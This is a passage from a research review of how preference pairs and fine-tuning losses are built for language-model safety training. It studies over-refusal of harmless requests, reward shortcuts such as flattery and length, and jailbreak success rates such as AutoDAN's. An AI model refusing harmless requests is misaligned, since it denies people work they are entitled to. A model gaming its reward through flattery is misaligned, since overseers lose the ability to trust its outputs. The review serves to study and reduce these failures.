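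Adding the right kind of harmless data did help. The researchers generated 11,955 harmless look-alikes of 18 types, including figurative language, historical questions and words with both a dangerous and an innocent meaning. They also built boundary pairs, in which two prompts share a subject but only one asks for something the model should refuse. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the other asks for a denunciation of the force's conduct.

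The table shows two of the changes they tested, each after four passes through the data.

| Change to the harmless data | Harmless prompts tested | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own checked answers replace another model's | XSTest | 15.2% | 5.2% |
| The same change, with borrowed refusals in the harmful data | XSTest | 25.2% | 4.4% |
| Harmless halves of boundary pairs added | Unseen boundary pairs | 32.9% | 4.2% |

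Adding the boundary data reduced refusals of harmful prompts only from 91.9% to 87.7%, which seems a good trade. The gain from using the model's own answers is some evidence for on-policy data, but those answers had also passed a check that the others had not. Changing only the random seed moved XSTest scores by up to 8 points, so the smaller differences between datasets mean little.

Over-refusal scores are also hard to compare across papers. López-Ávila and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B refused 2% of XSTest's safe prompts before training, while Wang, Huang and colleagues reported an over-refusal rate of 51% for the same model on XSTest. The two papers used different judges, and the SpecAlign sample may have included some of XSTest's unsafe prompts, which a model should refuse.

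There is also no neutral place to draw the boundary. A denunciation of a border agency, for example, could be propaganda or an ordinary opinion column. López-Ávila and colleagues describe this as a normative choice for whoever deploys the model, and a generator can only apply the boundary it is given.

### How to measure coverage

The easiest measures of diversity count distinct words or phrases. In Data Advisor's prompts, 91.8% of eight-word sequences were distinct, compared with less than 42% in the Self-Instruct data. But Data Advisor's generator had instructions to avoid the words in its examples, which would raise this score even if the subjects stayed the same. In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues criticise most safety datasets for focusing on varied wording and neglecting other dimensions of risk.

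Another approach converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the distances between prompts. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) calls this a coarse measure that gives little idea of how to improve a dataset. It also measures how much of a taxonomy the data covers, which identifies the empty branches. But a category can count as covered and still contain few prompts. In *Safety for Whom?*, two of the 18 types of look-alike supply nearly half of the prompts, while one type has only 60.

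*Inverting the Shield* (2026) compares a generated dataset with an existing baseline:

coverage = Σ wᵢ · 1[ minⱼ d(bᵢ, cⱼ) ≤ τ ]

Here bᵢ is a baseline prompt, cⱼ is a generated prompt and d is the distance between them. The bracket is 1 if some generated prompt lies within the threshold τ of bᵢ, and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is larger for baseline prompts that have few close neighbours, and the weights add to 1.

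Suppose a baseline has three similar prompts about diaries, each with a weight of 1/6, and one prompt unlike the others, about forged receipts, with a weight of 1/2. A generated set containing only diary prompts would match three of the four but score 50%. The weighting prevents a set from scoring high when it covers a common subject but misses a rare one.

This is probably the most useful of these measures for finding gaps relative to known data, but it can't reveal a harm that the baseline also lacks. The paper's novelty score swaps the two datasets and subtracts the result from 1, so it is higher for prompts unlike anything in the baseline. Data Advisor's more unusual categories would score well on it.

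*RACC* (2026) instead identifies safety-related features inside the model and checks which of them a set of test prompts activates, separately and in pairs. This could catch combinations that a taxonomy of single topics misses, although it depends on finding the right features.

### Do generated prompts resemble real requests?

None of these measures shows whether anyone would send the prompts. *Intent Laundering* (2026) argues that two widely used safety datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, contain far more openly incriminating wording than real wrongdoers would use. A model trained on such data could learn to detect that wording instead of harmful intent.

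*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared the same two datasets with 9,089 real messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The average similarity was 0.18 within the datasets and 0.057 between them and the real messages. A gap is expected, because the test prompts are harmful and most real messages are harmless. The right comparison would be with real malicious requests, but according to the paper, there is no known large public collection of them.

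More limited evidence suggests that a model's rewording may do little harm in itself. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) compared 184 harmful posts from the forum 4chan with versions rewritten by models without safeguards, and found no significant difference in how models handled the two. But these were posts, not requests, and each rewrite kept the original's subject, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model inventing requests from scratch would choose the subjects people actually ask about.

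Researchers have tried to make up for the missing data by starting from real events. *SSP-Bench* (2026) bases some of its prompts on reports of actual AI incidents. It also limits them to three sentences, on the grounds that real users write briefly. López-Ávila and colleagues instead deliberately generated more long prompts, because their pipeline otherwise produced too many short ones. It is hard to say which approach better matches the length of real harmful requests without a public record of them.

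## 2024 and 2025: why training on generated pairs can make a model less safe

Training on a preference dataset can make a model less safe even if the dataset covers every harm on a list. DPO trains a model on the difference between the two responses in a pair, so its effect depends on that difference. In 2024, researchers showed that training on pairs of similar responses could make a model refuse less often. In 2025, others reported poor safety after training on pairs whose responses were very easy to tell apart. These findings seem to require opposite fixes, but the studies also differed in their losses, their labels and the models that generated the responses.

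### Likelihood displacement

Because the DPO loss depends only on a − b, it can fall while both responses become less likely. In the earlier example, the loss would be the same if a were −4 and b were −9 instead of +2 and −3. The diary refusal would then be about 55 times less likely than before training, and the diary instructions about 8,100 times less likely. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so at least one other reply must become more likely, and the loss does not determine which.

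Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this problem likelihood displacement. The chosen responses become less likely on average even as the loss falls. This is harmless if the probability moves to other good refusals, but it can also move to unsafe answers.

The first experiments produced the effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and made "Yes" much more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" shifted it towards "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

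This happens because of how a model scores possible next words. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and has another list for each word. It scores a word by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which gives their dot product. Training on a pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen word's list minus the rejected word's.

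In an invented example, each word has only two numbers, and the first roughly measures how negative the word is. "No" is (3, 1), "Never" is (4, 0) and "Yes" is (−3, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), and moving the hidden state in that direction changes each word's score in proportion to its dot product with (−1, 1), which is −2 for "No", −4 for "Never" and +4 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, and the subtraction removes what they share.

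### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse harmful requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in its training set, drawn from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response; otherwise, a reward model picked between them. The chat models already had some safety training, so for more than 70% of prompts both responses were refusals.

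DPO on these pairs cut Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training data had no helpfulness examples that could have made the models more compliant, so the pairs must have caused the fall.

Constitutional AI's second stage probably produced many pairs like these too, but only its reward model trained on them directly.

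To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. It adds up the model's hidden states over all the positions in a response, giving H_w for the chosen response and H_l for the rejected one:

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. If H_w is (3, 1), a second refusal with H_l = (3, 0) scores 9 − 10 = −1, while diary instructions with H_l = (−1, 2) score −1 − 10 = −11.

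On general preference data, training on groups of pairs with higher CHES scores consistently caused larger drops in the probability of chosen responses. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these drops. Two refusals can therefore be too similar for DPO even if they share few words.

For the safety data, the researchers adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on this small set raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought the decline back. Changing the loss to include an SFT term for the chosen response also prevented the decline, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

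Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is wasteful, even when pairs are easy to generate. A simpler filter might have much the same effect, because the high-scoring pairs mostly contained two refusals or two compliant answers. The judge had already labelled these pairs, so a developer could drop them without computing CHES. Training on either kind of pair alone was enough to reduce refusals.

### Displacement without a loss of safety

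These were small models by current standards, but *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes likelihood displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its variants. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces most of the shift to a small number of outlier tokens.

But displacement does not always make a model less safe. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained base models from eight families on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. DPO made the models much safer on average, but they also refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers. The researchers tracked a Gemma-2 run in which the chosen responses became much less likely. The lost probability presumably went mostly to other safe replies, including refusals of questions the model should have answered.

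Their own loss adds a penalty when either response's probability moves away from its starting value:

penalty = ln cosh(a/2) + ln cosh(b/2)

The function ln cosh is 0 at 0 and grows in both directions. The penalty is about 1.3 when a = +2 and b = −3, and about 5.1 when a = −4 and b = −9, whereas DPO assigns both cases the same loss. Models trained with the new loss came close to DPO's safety scores, with less over-refusal and better answers. The comparison somewhat favours the new loss, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings but used the published defaults for the other methods.

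### Pairs from different sources

In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues found that taking the chosen response from a much better model worked badly for safety, though it is a natural remedy if similar responses cause the trouble. They fine-tuned six base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then trained each with DPO on seven versions of a safety dataset, which had the same 10,000 prompts and differed only in their responses. A reward model picked the "best" and "worst" responses in the versions that used them.

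The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 16% | 14% |
| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same six | 26% | 28% |
| Original, labelled by people | Original, labelled by people | 27% | 26% |
| Best from 11 models, some much larger | Worst from the same 11 | 30% | 22% |
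| A larger model's | The model's own | 50% | 55% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 56% | 54% |
| The one people had chosen | The model's own | 64% | 57% |

Self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate for all six models. The same methods made little difference to scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning when the researchers applied them to general prompts, so the damage seems specific to safety.

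The exact rates are less certain, because each comes from the first 100 prompts in AdvBench. With samples this small, the 11-point gap between self-generated and human-labelled pairs for Llama-3.1-8B could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 22 points. The 40-point gap between self-generated pairs and pairs containing GPT-4o's responses is far too large to be due to chance. Self-generated pairs also did better in a repeat of the experiment with training prompts from Anthropic's HH data.

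The ranking also depends on the definition of a successful attack. The main figures count only answers that GPT-4o gave the worst score on a five-point scale. A cruder measure counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase. By that measure, the pool of 11 models did best: attacks succeeded 36% of the time on average, compared with 54% for self-generated pairs. The cruder measure is probably less accurate, since a model can decline without a stock phrase, but GPT-4o's scores are imperfect too. In one published example, it gave the worst score to an answer that described what an attack program should do but contained no code.

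The full safety results show that some pairs work worse than others, but they have no row for the models before DPO, so they don't show whether any pairs made a model less safe. Wang and colleagues also did not test for over-refusal, so some of the advantage of self-generated pairs could come from models refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

### Learning a shortcut

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to correlate with the right answer in its training data. If GPT-4o wrote every chosen response, a model can lower its loss by sounding more like GPT-4o. The model could then answer the diary request with well-organised advice on how to avoid getting caught.

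To test how easily such a feature could separate the responses, they trained a linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum of features to decide whether a response is chosen or rejected. The classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly when the chosen responses came from GPT-4o, but its scores for the groups overlapped when the pairs were self-generated.

The training losses fit this explanation. With GPT-4o's responses, the loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, whereas it fell slowly with self-generated pairs. Once the loss is near zero, DPO barely changes the model. If an easy cue drives the loss that low, the model will learn little from further training about anything harder, such as which requests to refuse.

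Across all the models and datasets, attack success rates were lowest when separability was moderate. When the classifier could not reliably tell the responses apart, the responses may have differed too little in safety, or some labels may have been wrong. This is only a correlation, and the datasets also differed in other ways.

Wang and colleagues then tried to remove three possible shortcuts from the pairs that set human-chosen responses against the model's own:

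| Change to the data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Average length matched | 49% |
| Stray formatting removed | 60% |
| Responses matched for relevance to the prompt | 53% |

None of the changes clearly helped. This does not fully rule out these features, because the researchers removed them one at a time, and two sets of responses with the same average length can still differ in their spread of lengths. Rerunning the classifier on the altered data would have shown whether the responses were still easy to separate. The experiments show a pattern consistent with a shortcut but don't identify the shortcut.

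Reward models learn shortcuts too. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, discuss shortcuts such as length, an agreeable tone and flattery of the user. A reward model that relies on one of these can rank its training data well but do much worse where the feature no longer goes with the better response. Their method, PRISM, requires a larger score gap when two responses have similar shortcut features, which puts more weight on pairs that a shortcut can't explain. It also penalises any correlation between those features and the model's scores.

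PRISM improved accuracy on unfamiliar preference data, but it requires a developer to list the suspect features in advance. That would be hard for Wang and colleagues' data, where controlling for the obvious features did not help. RLCD words its two prompts as similarly as possible to try to keep such features out of the data.

### Were the labels right?

Another explanation for these results is that many of the labels were wrong. In the three worst datasets, a fixed rule labeled the model's own response as rejected, whatever it contained. In the other four, a person or a reward model had compared the two responses.

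The models had already undergone SFT on safety data, so they would have refused at least some of the 10,000 prompts. Under the fixed rule, each of those refusals became a rejected response. If GPT-4o also refused, the pair contained two refusals, like the pairs that reduced refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment. In the dataset with human-chosen responses, a refusal could even be rejected in favor of an unsafe answer that people had picked as the better of two bad ones.

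The averages support this explanation. The pool of 11 models mixed many sources but used a reward model to choose between them, and its rate was 22%, slightly better than the 26% for human-labelled data. The three datasets with a fixed rule averaged 54% to 57%. Mixing sources therefore seems to have done less damage than labelling responses by source. Self-generated pairs still did better than the mixed pools, so the source probably mattered somewhat.

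Safer-Instruct is also hard to reconcile with the claim that contrast itself is harmful. A classifier could surely distinguish its forum posts from GPT-4's replies, yet DPO on those pairs made the model much safer. One possible reason is that GPT-4's replies were the rejected responses in the helpfulness half of the data, so a model could not do well on both halves just by writing more like GPT-4.

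Razin and colleagues' results show that training on self-generated pairs can make a model less safe. Their models wrote both responses in each pair, as Wang and colleagues' did, but refusals fell sharply. The starting models may explain the difference. Razin and colleagues' models already refused most prompts, so both responses were usually refusals. Wang and colleagues started with less guarded models and paired the best and worst of several responses, which makes a pair with one safe and one unsafe answer more likely.

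### PT-ALIGN and extreme contrast

While Wang and colleagues found the best results at moderate separability, Xu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs*, argue for making the two responses as different as possible. Their method, PT-ALIGN, has the model being trained write almost everything:

1. The model divides ten categories of harm into narrower topics and writes harmful instructions for each topic, with ten seed examples as a guide.
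2. The researchers write the opening of a rule for safe behaviour and of another for harmful behaviour. The model continues each opening into a full set of rules.
3. The model answers every instruction twice, once under each set of rules. It also sees three worked examples for each kind of answer, including the reasoning behind them.
4. The researchers remove the rules, examples and reasoning, which leaves only the instruction, the safe response and the toxic response.

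This produced 16,020 triples from LLaMA2-13B. Xu and colleagues say the method needs fewer than 50 human annotations. People may have written even less than that suggests, since Google's Gemini wrote the seed instructions and the example responses. Step 3 also depends on a model with weak safeguards.

The two responses in a triple have the same author, as in RLCD, but the training is different. PT-ALIGN uses ordinary SFT on the safe response and adds a penalty for each token of the toxic one:

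penalty per token = −0.4 × ln(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the model gives that token. This is unlikelihood training, which researchers first used to stop models from repeating themselves. A toxic token with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.92, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of only 0.004. Because the loss shrinks as the token becomes less likely, it needs no reversal like the one Bhardwaj and Poria added to keep their model from collapsing.

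The penalty also skips any opening words that the two responses share. If the safe response starts "Reading the diary would betray her trust" and the toxic one starts "Reading the diary is easy", the penalty begins at "is", so it does not penalize the three words that the safe response also needs. It applies to every later token in the toxic response, including harmless ones. When Xu and colleagues stopped skipping the shared words, the model picked the more harmless of two answers 96.6% of the time instead of 98.3%. Judging by the percentages, that is probably a difference of one question.

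### Does the loss explain the disagreement?

Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA2-13B on the same data in several ways, which helps separate the effect of the pairs from the effect of the loss. Harm scores come from a model that rates answers to unsafe prompts, and lower is better. The last two columns show how often the trained model picked the better answer in a multiple-choice test.

| Training | Harm score | More harmless answer picked | More helpful answer picked |
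|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 74.1% | 81.4% |
| DPO | 1.12 | 77.6% | 79.7% |
| SFT on safe responses only | 0.43 | 98.3% | 76.3% |
| PT-ALIGN | 0.30 | 98.3% | 81.4% |

DPO did much worse than SFT trained only on the safe responses, although DPO also used the toxic ones. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that DPO does badly on pairs with an obvious contrast. PT-ALIGN did best on the same pairs, so the loss appears to explain much of DPO's poor result. In DPO, a wide gap between the two responses shrinks the updates for both, even if the safe response has become less likely. PT-ALIGN's SFT term keeps raising the probability of the safe response regardless of the gap.

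The DPO run may have been at a disadvantage, however, because it appears to have started directly from the base model. Developers usually do SFT first, so a run that used SFT and then DPO would be a fairer test.

The use of a single source model is a less convincing explanation. It removes differences in style between two models, but the model still wrote its safe and toxic responses under different rules and examples. When Xu and colleagues plotted numerical representations of the responses, the safe and toxic ones formed distinct clusters, so a linear classifier might separate them easily too. Replacing PT-ALIGN's safe responses with GPT-4o's, while keeping everything else the same, would show whether using a single model matters.

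SFT alone cut the harm score from 2.21 to 0.43, and adding the toxic responses changed it little. Their main benefit may have been restoring the helpfulness score, though that gain was only about three questions. In a separate test with AutoDAN, an automated attack that repeatedly rewords requests, PT-ALIGN reduced the attack success rate from 29.4% to 0.5%, compared with 5.1% for Meta's chat version of LLaMA2-13B. Xu and colleagues did not report how often the model refused harmless requests, so it is unclear how much of this safety came from excessive caution.

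### The squeezing effect

Training can also go wrong when the model would hardly ever write the rejected response, which is common with off-policy data such as Safer-Instruct's forum posts. Ren and Sutherland (2024) showed in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that lowering the probability of an already unlikely output mostly raises the probability of whatever the model already favours. They call this the squeezing effect.

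A model turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A training step that lowers the probability of one option also raises the scores of the others, in proportion to their current probabilities. The table shows one large step for an invented model with four possible next words.

| Word | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95.7% | 88.6% |
| B | 6% | 2.8% | 6.9% |
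| C | 3% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Lowering the probability of D, which was already unlikely, more than halves the probability of B, even though the step didn't target B. If B is the first word of a good refusal, the model is now less likely to start that refusal. Lowering the probability of A, the word the model would usually write, makes all three alternatives more likely.

DPO also pushes the chosen response up, and at the first word the two pushes cancel the squeezing. Ren explains in his thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), why this does not last. Once the two responses differ, the model predicts each next word from different preceding text, so the pushes no longer act on the same set of probabilities. He also found that squeezing built up in a toy model with 16 words, even when he trained it on equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

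Ren and Sutherland tested the theory on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and rephrasings of both became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they went through the chosen response word by word and recorded the model's most likely next word at each point. The log-probability of the resulting sequence rose from −113 to −63. Such a sequence need not make sense, and heavy squeezing can make a model repeat stock phrases.

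The effect of squeezing on safety should depend on which reply the model is already most likely to give. A model that is most likely to comply with a harmful request could comply more often, while one that usually refuses could give a stock refusal more often, perhaps even to harmless requests. Ren and Sutherland did not test either possibility.

It is more useful to separate the causes of the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement than to treat the two as one phenomenon, as *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does, because the causes call for different changes to the data. Razin and colleagues point to pairs whose two responses are too similar. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, points to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks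 far below the chosen ones. Either cause can make the chosen response less likely. Sampling responses from the model itself mainly addresses the second cause, and it did not protect Razin and colleagues' models from the first.

Unlikelihood training should cause less squeezing than DPO. It lowers a token's score by an amount proportional to the token's probability, p, so it has almost no effect on a token with a probability of 1%. The corresponding part of DPO's update is proportional to 1 − p, so it is strongest for such unlikely tokens. This may be another reason why PT-ALIGN's loss did better on the same pairs, though Xu and colleagues did not measure which outputs gained probability.

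### Fine-tuning on the rejected responses first

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to make the rejected responses more likely before DPO starts, by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses. They then run DPO as usual. The table shows how often two model judges preferred the resulting model to one trained with ordinary SFT and the same amount of DPO.

| Passes through the data with DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude 3 as judge |
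|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the new model was slightly worse, as expected after training on worse responses. It then overtook the other model, although its advantage was smaller at every stage in Claude 3's evaluations.

The judges were comparing helpfulness, and the method is much riskier for safety data. Ren and Sutherland justify it partly by arguing that both responses in a pair are often reasonably good, but diary instructions are not, and more dangerous text is even worse. The first stage would teach the model to comply with harmful requests, and DPO would then have to undo this for every kind of harmful request, including kinds missing from the dataset. Sampling rejected responses from the model avoids the first stage, but a judge then has to label them, and safer models produce fewer unsafe ones.

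## 2025 and 2026: how developers now build and use the pairs

Developers have dealt with the shortage of unsafe responses in different ways. NVIDIA collects them from several models and uses the pairs only to train a judge, while other teams sample responses from the model they are training and filter them. One team tried preference pairs three times without a useful result and went back to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A method from September 2026 corrects the model during generation and so needs no stored rejected responses. Apart from NVIDIA's judge, none of the models trained in these ways has more than about 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the strongest current models.

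### Pairs that train a judge

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an open model from the chip company NVIDIA. Its harmful prompts came from four existing collections, two of which cover common attempts to get round a model's safeguards. With the diary request, its pipeline would work roughly like this:

1. Five open models answer the request under instructions to respond safely. Their refusals are candidates for the chosen response.
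2. The models also produce unsafe answers, some in reply to the plain request and some in reply to prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. These are candidates for the rejected response.
3. For a harmless request, such as how to stop a flatmate reading one's diary, the models first answer normally. They then answer under instructions to refuse, and these over-refusals are the rejected candidates.
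4. Filters, including a safety classifier, remove unsafe answers from the chosen candidates and safe answers from the rejected candidates for harmful prompts.
5. The pipeline picks one chosen and one rejected response at random for each prompt.

Step 4 guards against pairs in which both responses are safe, a problem that weakened the Hausa data. Step 5 should make it harder for a model to learn the shortcut that *More is Less* blamed for its worst results, because any of the five models can supply either response. The shortcut probably still works to some extent, since the models with the weakest safeguards will supply more of the unsafe responses.

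Over-refusals are easy to collect, and they stop the judge from doing well simply by preferring refusals. But real over-refusals tend to occur when a harmless request sounds dangerous. When a model is instructed to refuse an obviously innocent question, the resulting pair is correct but probably too easy to teach much about the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse.

NVIDIA mixed these pairs with human preference data and used them to train a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model as a generative reward model, which reasons in words before it gives its scores. It reads two responses, scores the helpfulness of each from 1 to 5, and gives a ranking from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Reinforcement learning rewards it for matching the reference values:

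reward = −10f − |p₁ − g₁| − |p₂ − g₂| − |p_r − g_r|

Here p is the model's prediction, g is the reference value, and the subscript r marks the ranking. The term f is 1 if the output has the wrong format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the diary instructions come first with a reference score of 1, the refusal has a reference score of 5, and the reference ranking is 6. Predictions of 2, 4 and 5 would earn −3, and a perfect answer would earn 0.

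The finished judge then guides Nemotron's own training. Nemotron writes 16 responses to a prompt, and the judge compares each response with the next, and the last with the first. This takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to cover every pair. Each response appears first in one comparison and second in another, which reduces the effect of any bias towards one position.

Nemotron itself never trains on the rejected responses, so findings about DPO may not apply to it. Likelihood displacement and the squeezing effect occur when a loss acts directly on the probabilities of the chosen and rejected texts. Nemotron's reinforcement learning instead changes the probabilities of responses it has just generated. A reward model can still learn shortcuts, but it needs less on-policy data from Nemotron because it must recognise unsafe answers from any source.

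NVIDIA doesn't report results without the safety pairs, so their contribution is unknown. It tried DPO on another fault, in which the model called tools it didn't have. On a set of science questions, 50 training steps cut the rate of this fault from 8.33% to 0.7%. NVIDIA left DPO out of the released model because reinforcement learning had done about as well.

### Filtering by score and length

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two Japanese models whose preference training uses DPO and no reinforcement learning. The safety prompts come from a machine-generated extension of AnswerCarefully, a Japanese safety dataset. Each model answers every prompt four times, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scores the answers for safety from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response.

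A pair survives only if the better answer scores at least 4, the scores differ by at least 1, and the longer answer has no more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter. Some invented pairs show how these rules work:

| Better answer | Worse answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score 5, 60 tokens | Score 1, 80 tokens | Kept |
| Score 5, 60 tokens | Score 4, 70 tokens | Kept |
| Score 3, 60 tokens | Score 1, 70 tokens | Dropped, because the better answer isn't safe enough |
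| Score 5, 40 tokens | Score 1, 300 tokens | Dropped, because the lengths differ too much |

The second pair may well contain two safe answers, in which case the model would learn little about harm from it through DPO. The fourth has a short refusal and a full set of harmful instructions, so it has the clearest contrast in safety. The length rule stops the model from learning that shorter answers are better, but it may also discard many of the pairs in which one answer is unsafe. A larger minimum gap, perhaps with a looser length limit, would favour those pairs.

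The remaining safety pairs made up less than 1% of each model's training dataset, with 1,193 out of 154,561 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1,327 out of 144,131 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The 8B model's own answers supplied 702 pairs when it reasoned briefly and 227 when it reasoned at length. Longer reasoning may have made its four answers more consistently safe, so fewer of them had a gap in their scores.

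GPT-5.4 scored the safety of answers to 336 AnswerCarefully test questions. The two models averaged 3.69 and 3.70 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of the model that had scored the training data, and 4.43 for GPT-5.4's own answers. These scores are for the two finished models, whose SFT data included AnswerCarefully's training examples, repeated 16 times. It is therefore unclear how much DPO contributed, and with so few safety pairs its effect may have been small.

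### Whose refusal to use

In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two sources of chosen responses for a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model from the Chinese video platform Bilibili. The first was refusals written by people, which they paired with the model's own answers as the rejected responses. The second was refusals the model itself wrote when instructed to refuse.

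Training on the human refusals made the model refuse too often and lose abilities it had learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training on the self-generated refusals taught it to refuse unsafe requests without either side effect, so Li and colleagues adopted them. They don't publish figures for the comparison.

Their explanation is that the human refusals had high perplexity. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and equals e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 3 means the model is about as uncertain at each token as if it had three equally likely options. A 50-token refusal with a perplexity of 3 has a log-probability of about −55. With a perplexity of 20, it is about −150, so the model has to change much more to produce that text. A larger change is more likely to affect its answers to other requests.

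The two kinds of refusal also differed in content, at least in the example Li and colleagues give. The human refusal apologises, declines to answer "for now" and invites another question, so it could follow any request, whereas the model's refusal names what the model won't help with. Kim and Kim found that repeated stock wording encourages over-refusal even in plain SFT, so the generic wording may have caused some of the damage. Human refusals written for each request would make a fairer comparison.

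The result partly agrees with *More is Less*, where self-generated pairs also worked best. But pairing outside responses with the model's own made the models in that paper too willing to comply, whereas it made Bilibili's model refuse too much.

### A perfect training score and no refusals

On-policy pairs can fail too. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe three attempts to use DPO for safety on two generations of a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model:

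- The first used ready-made pairs from a Portuguese dataset. It over-optimised the model without making it safer.
- The second used pairs generated by the model itself, with refusals as the chosen responses and its harmful answers as the rejected ones.
- The third used about 28,400 pairs made by other developers, along with a second public dataset.

None of the attempts stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. The second is the most informative because it looked successful by the usual training measures. By the end of training, the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly, with an average margin of 1.03, but it refused none of 16 new harmful prompts and none of four prompts it had trained on.

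The published figures help explain how this can happen. The margin is β(a − b), where a and b are the log-ratios from the DPO loss, and β was 0.1. The chosen responses contributed 0.85 to the margin, so a was 8.5 and b was about −1.8. A typical chosen refusal had become about 5,000 times as likely as before, and a typical rejected answer about a sixth as likely. But any particular refusal of several dozen words starts out so unlikely that it remains very unlikely even after this increase. Making one wording of a harmful answer less likely also leaves many others available.

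Menezes and colleagues point out that the training measure compares two complete texts, but the model's behaviour depends largely on how it begins its answer. If a model opens with a refusal 0.01% of the time and training makes that opening a hundred times as likely, the model will still start to comply in about 99% of cases.

A margin has no maximum, so it cannot be "perfect", as they call it. At a margin of 1.03, the DPO loss is about 0.31, down from 0.69 at the start, and it could still have fallen further. A longer run or a smaller β might have changed the model's behaviour. The attempt is good evidence that developers should test what a model writes, but much weaker evidence that DPO cannot work on such a model. With only 16 test prompts, the true refusal rate could also have been as high as about 20%.

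SFT then worked. The researchers trained the second-generation model on 1,539 refusals, mixed with helpful answers to harmless requests and general instruction data. They needed three versions to get the balance right:

| Version | Helpful examples | General data in the mix | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 145 | 10.6% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 145 | 48.7% | 87.5% | 23.5% |
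| 4 | 280 | 48.3% | 93.8% | 11.8% |

Version 3 still refused some requests it should have answered, such as how to help a friend in crisis, so version 4 included extra copies of good answers to such requests. The tests had only 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts, so one answer changes the score on harmful prompts by about 6 points and the score on harmless prompts by about 3.

In a further experiment, the researchers varied only the share of general data in the mix. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% at a 10% share to 5.9% at 50%. It rose to 11.8% at 60%, but that increase was only two prompts.

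In a larger test, version 4 refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts, up from roughly 1 to 3% before the safety training. It also refused 9.2% of 184 harmless prompts. The researchers read the six answers to harmful prompts that their automatic check hadn't counted as refusals and found only one real failure.

The SFT and DPO runs used different data, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the two methods. All three DPO attempts also came before the safety SFT, when the model almost never refused. SFT seems better than DPO for introducing a response that a model hardly ever gives, though DPO can strengthen one that it already gives sometimes.

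### Prompts that draw both kinds of answer

One way to get the most from DPO is to choose prompts on which the model's behaviour is still unsettled. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) build such prompts in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*.

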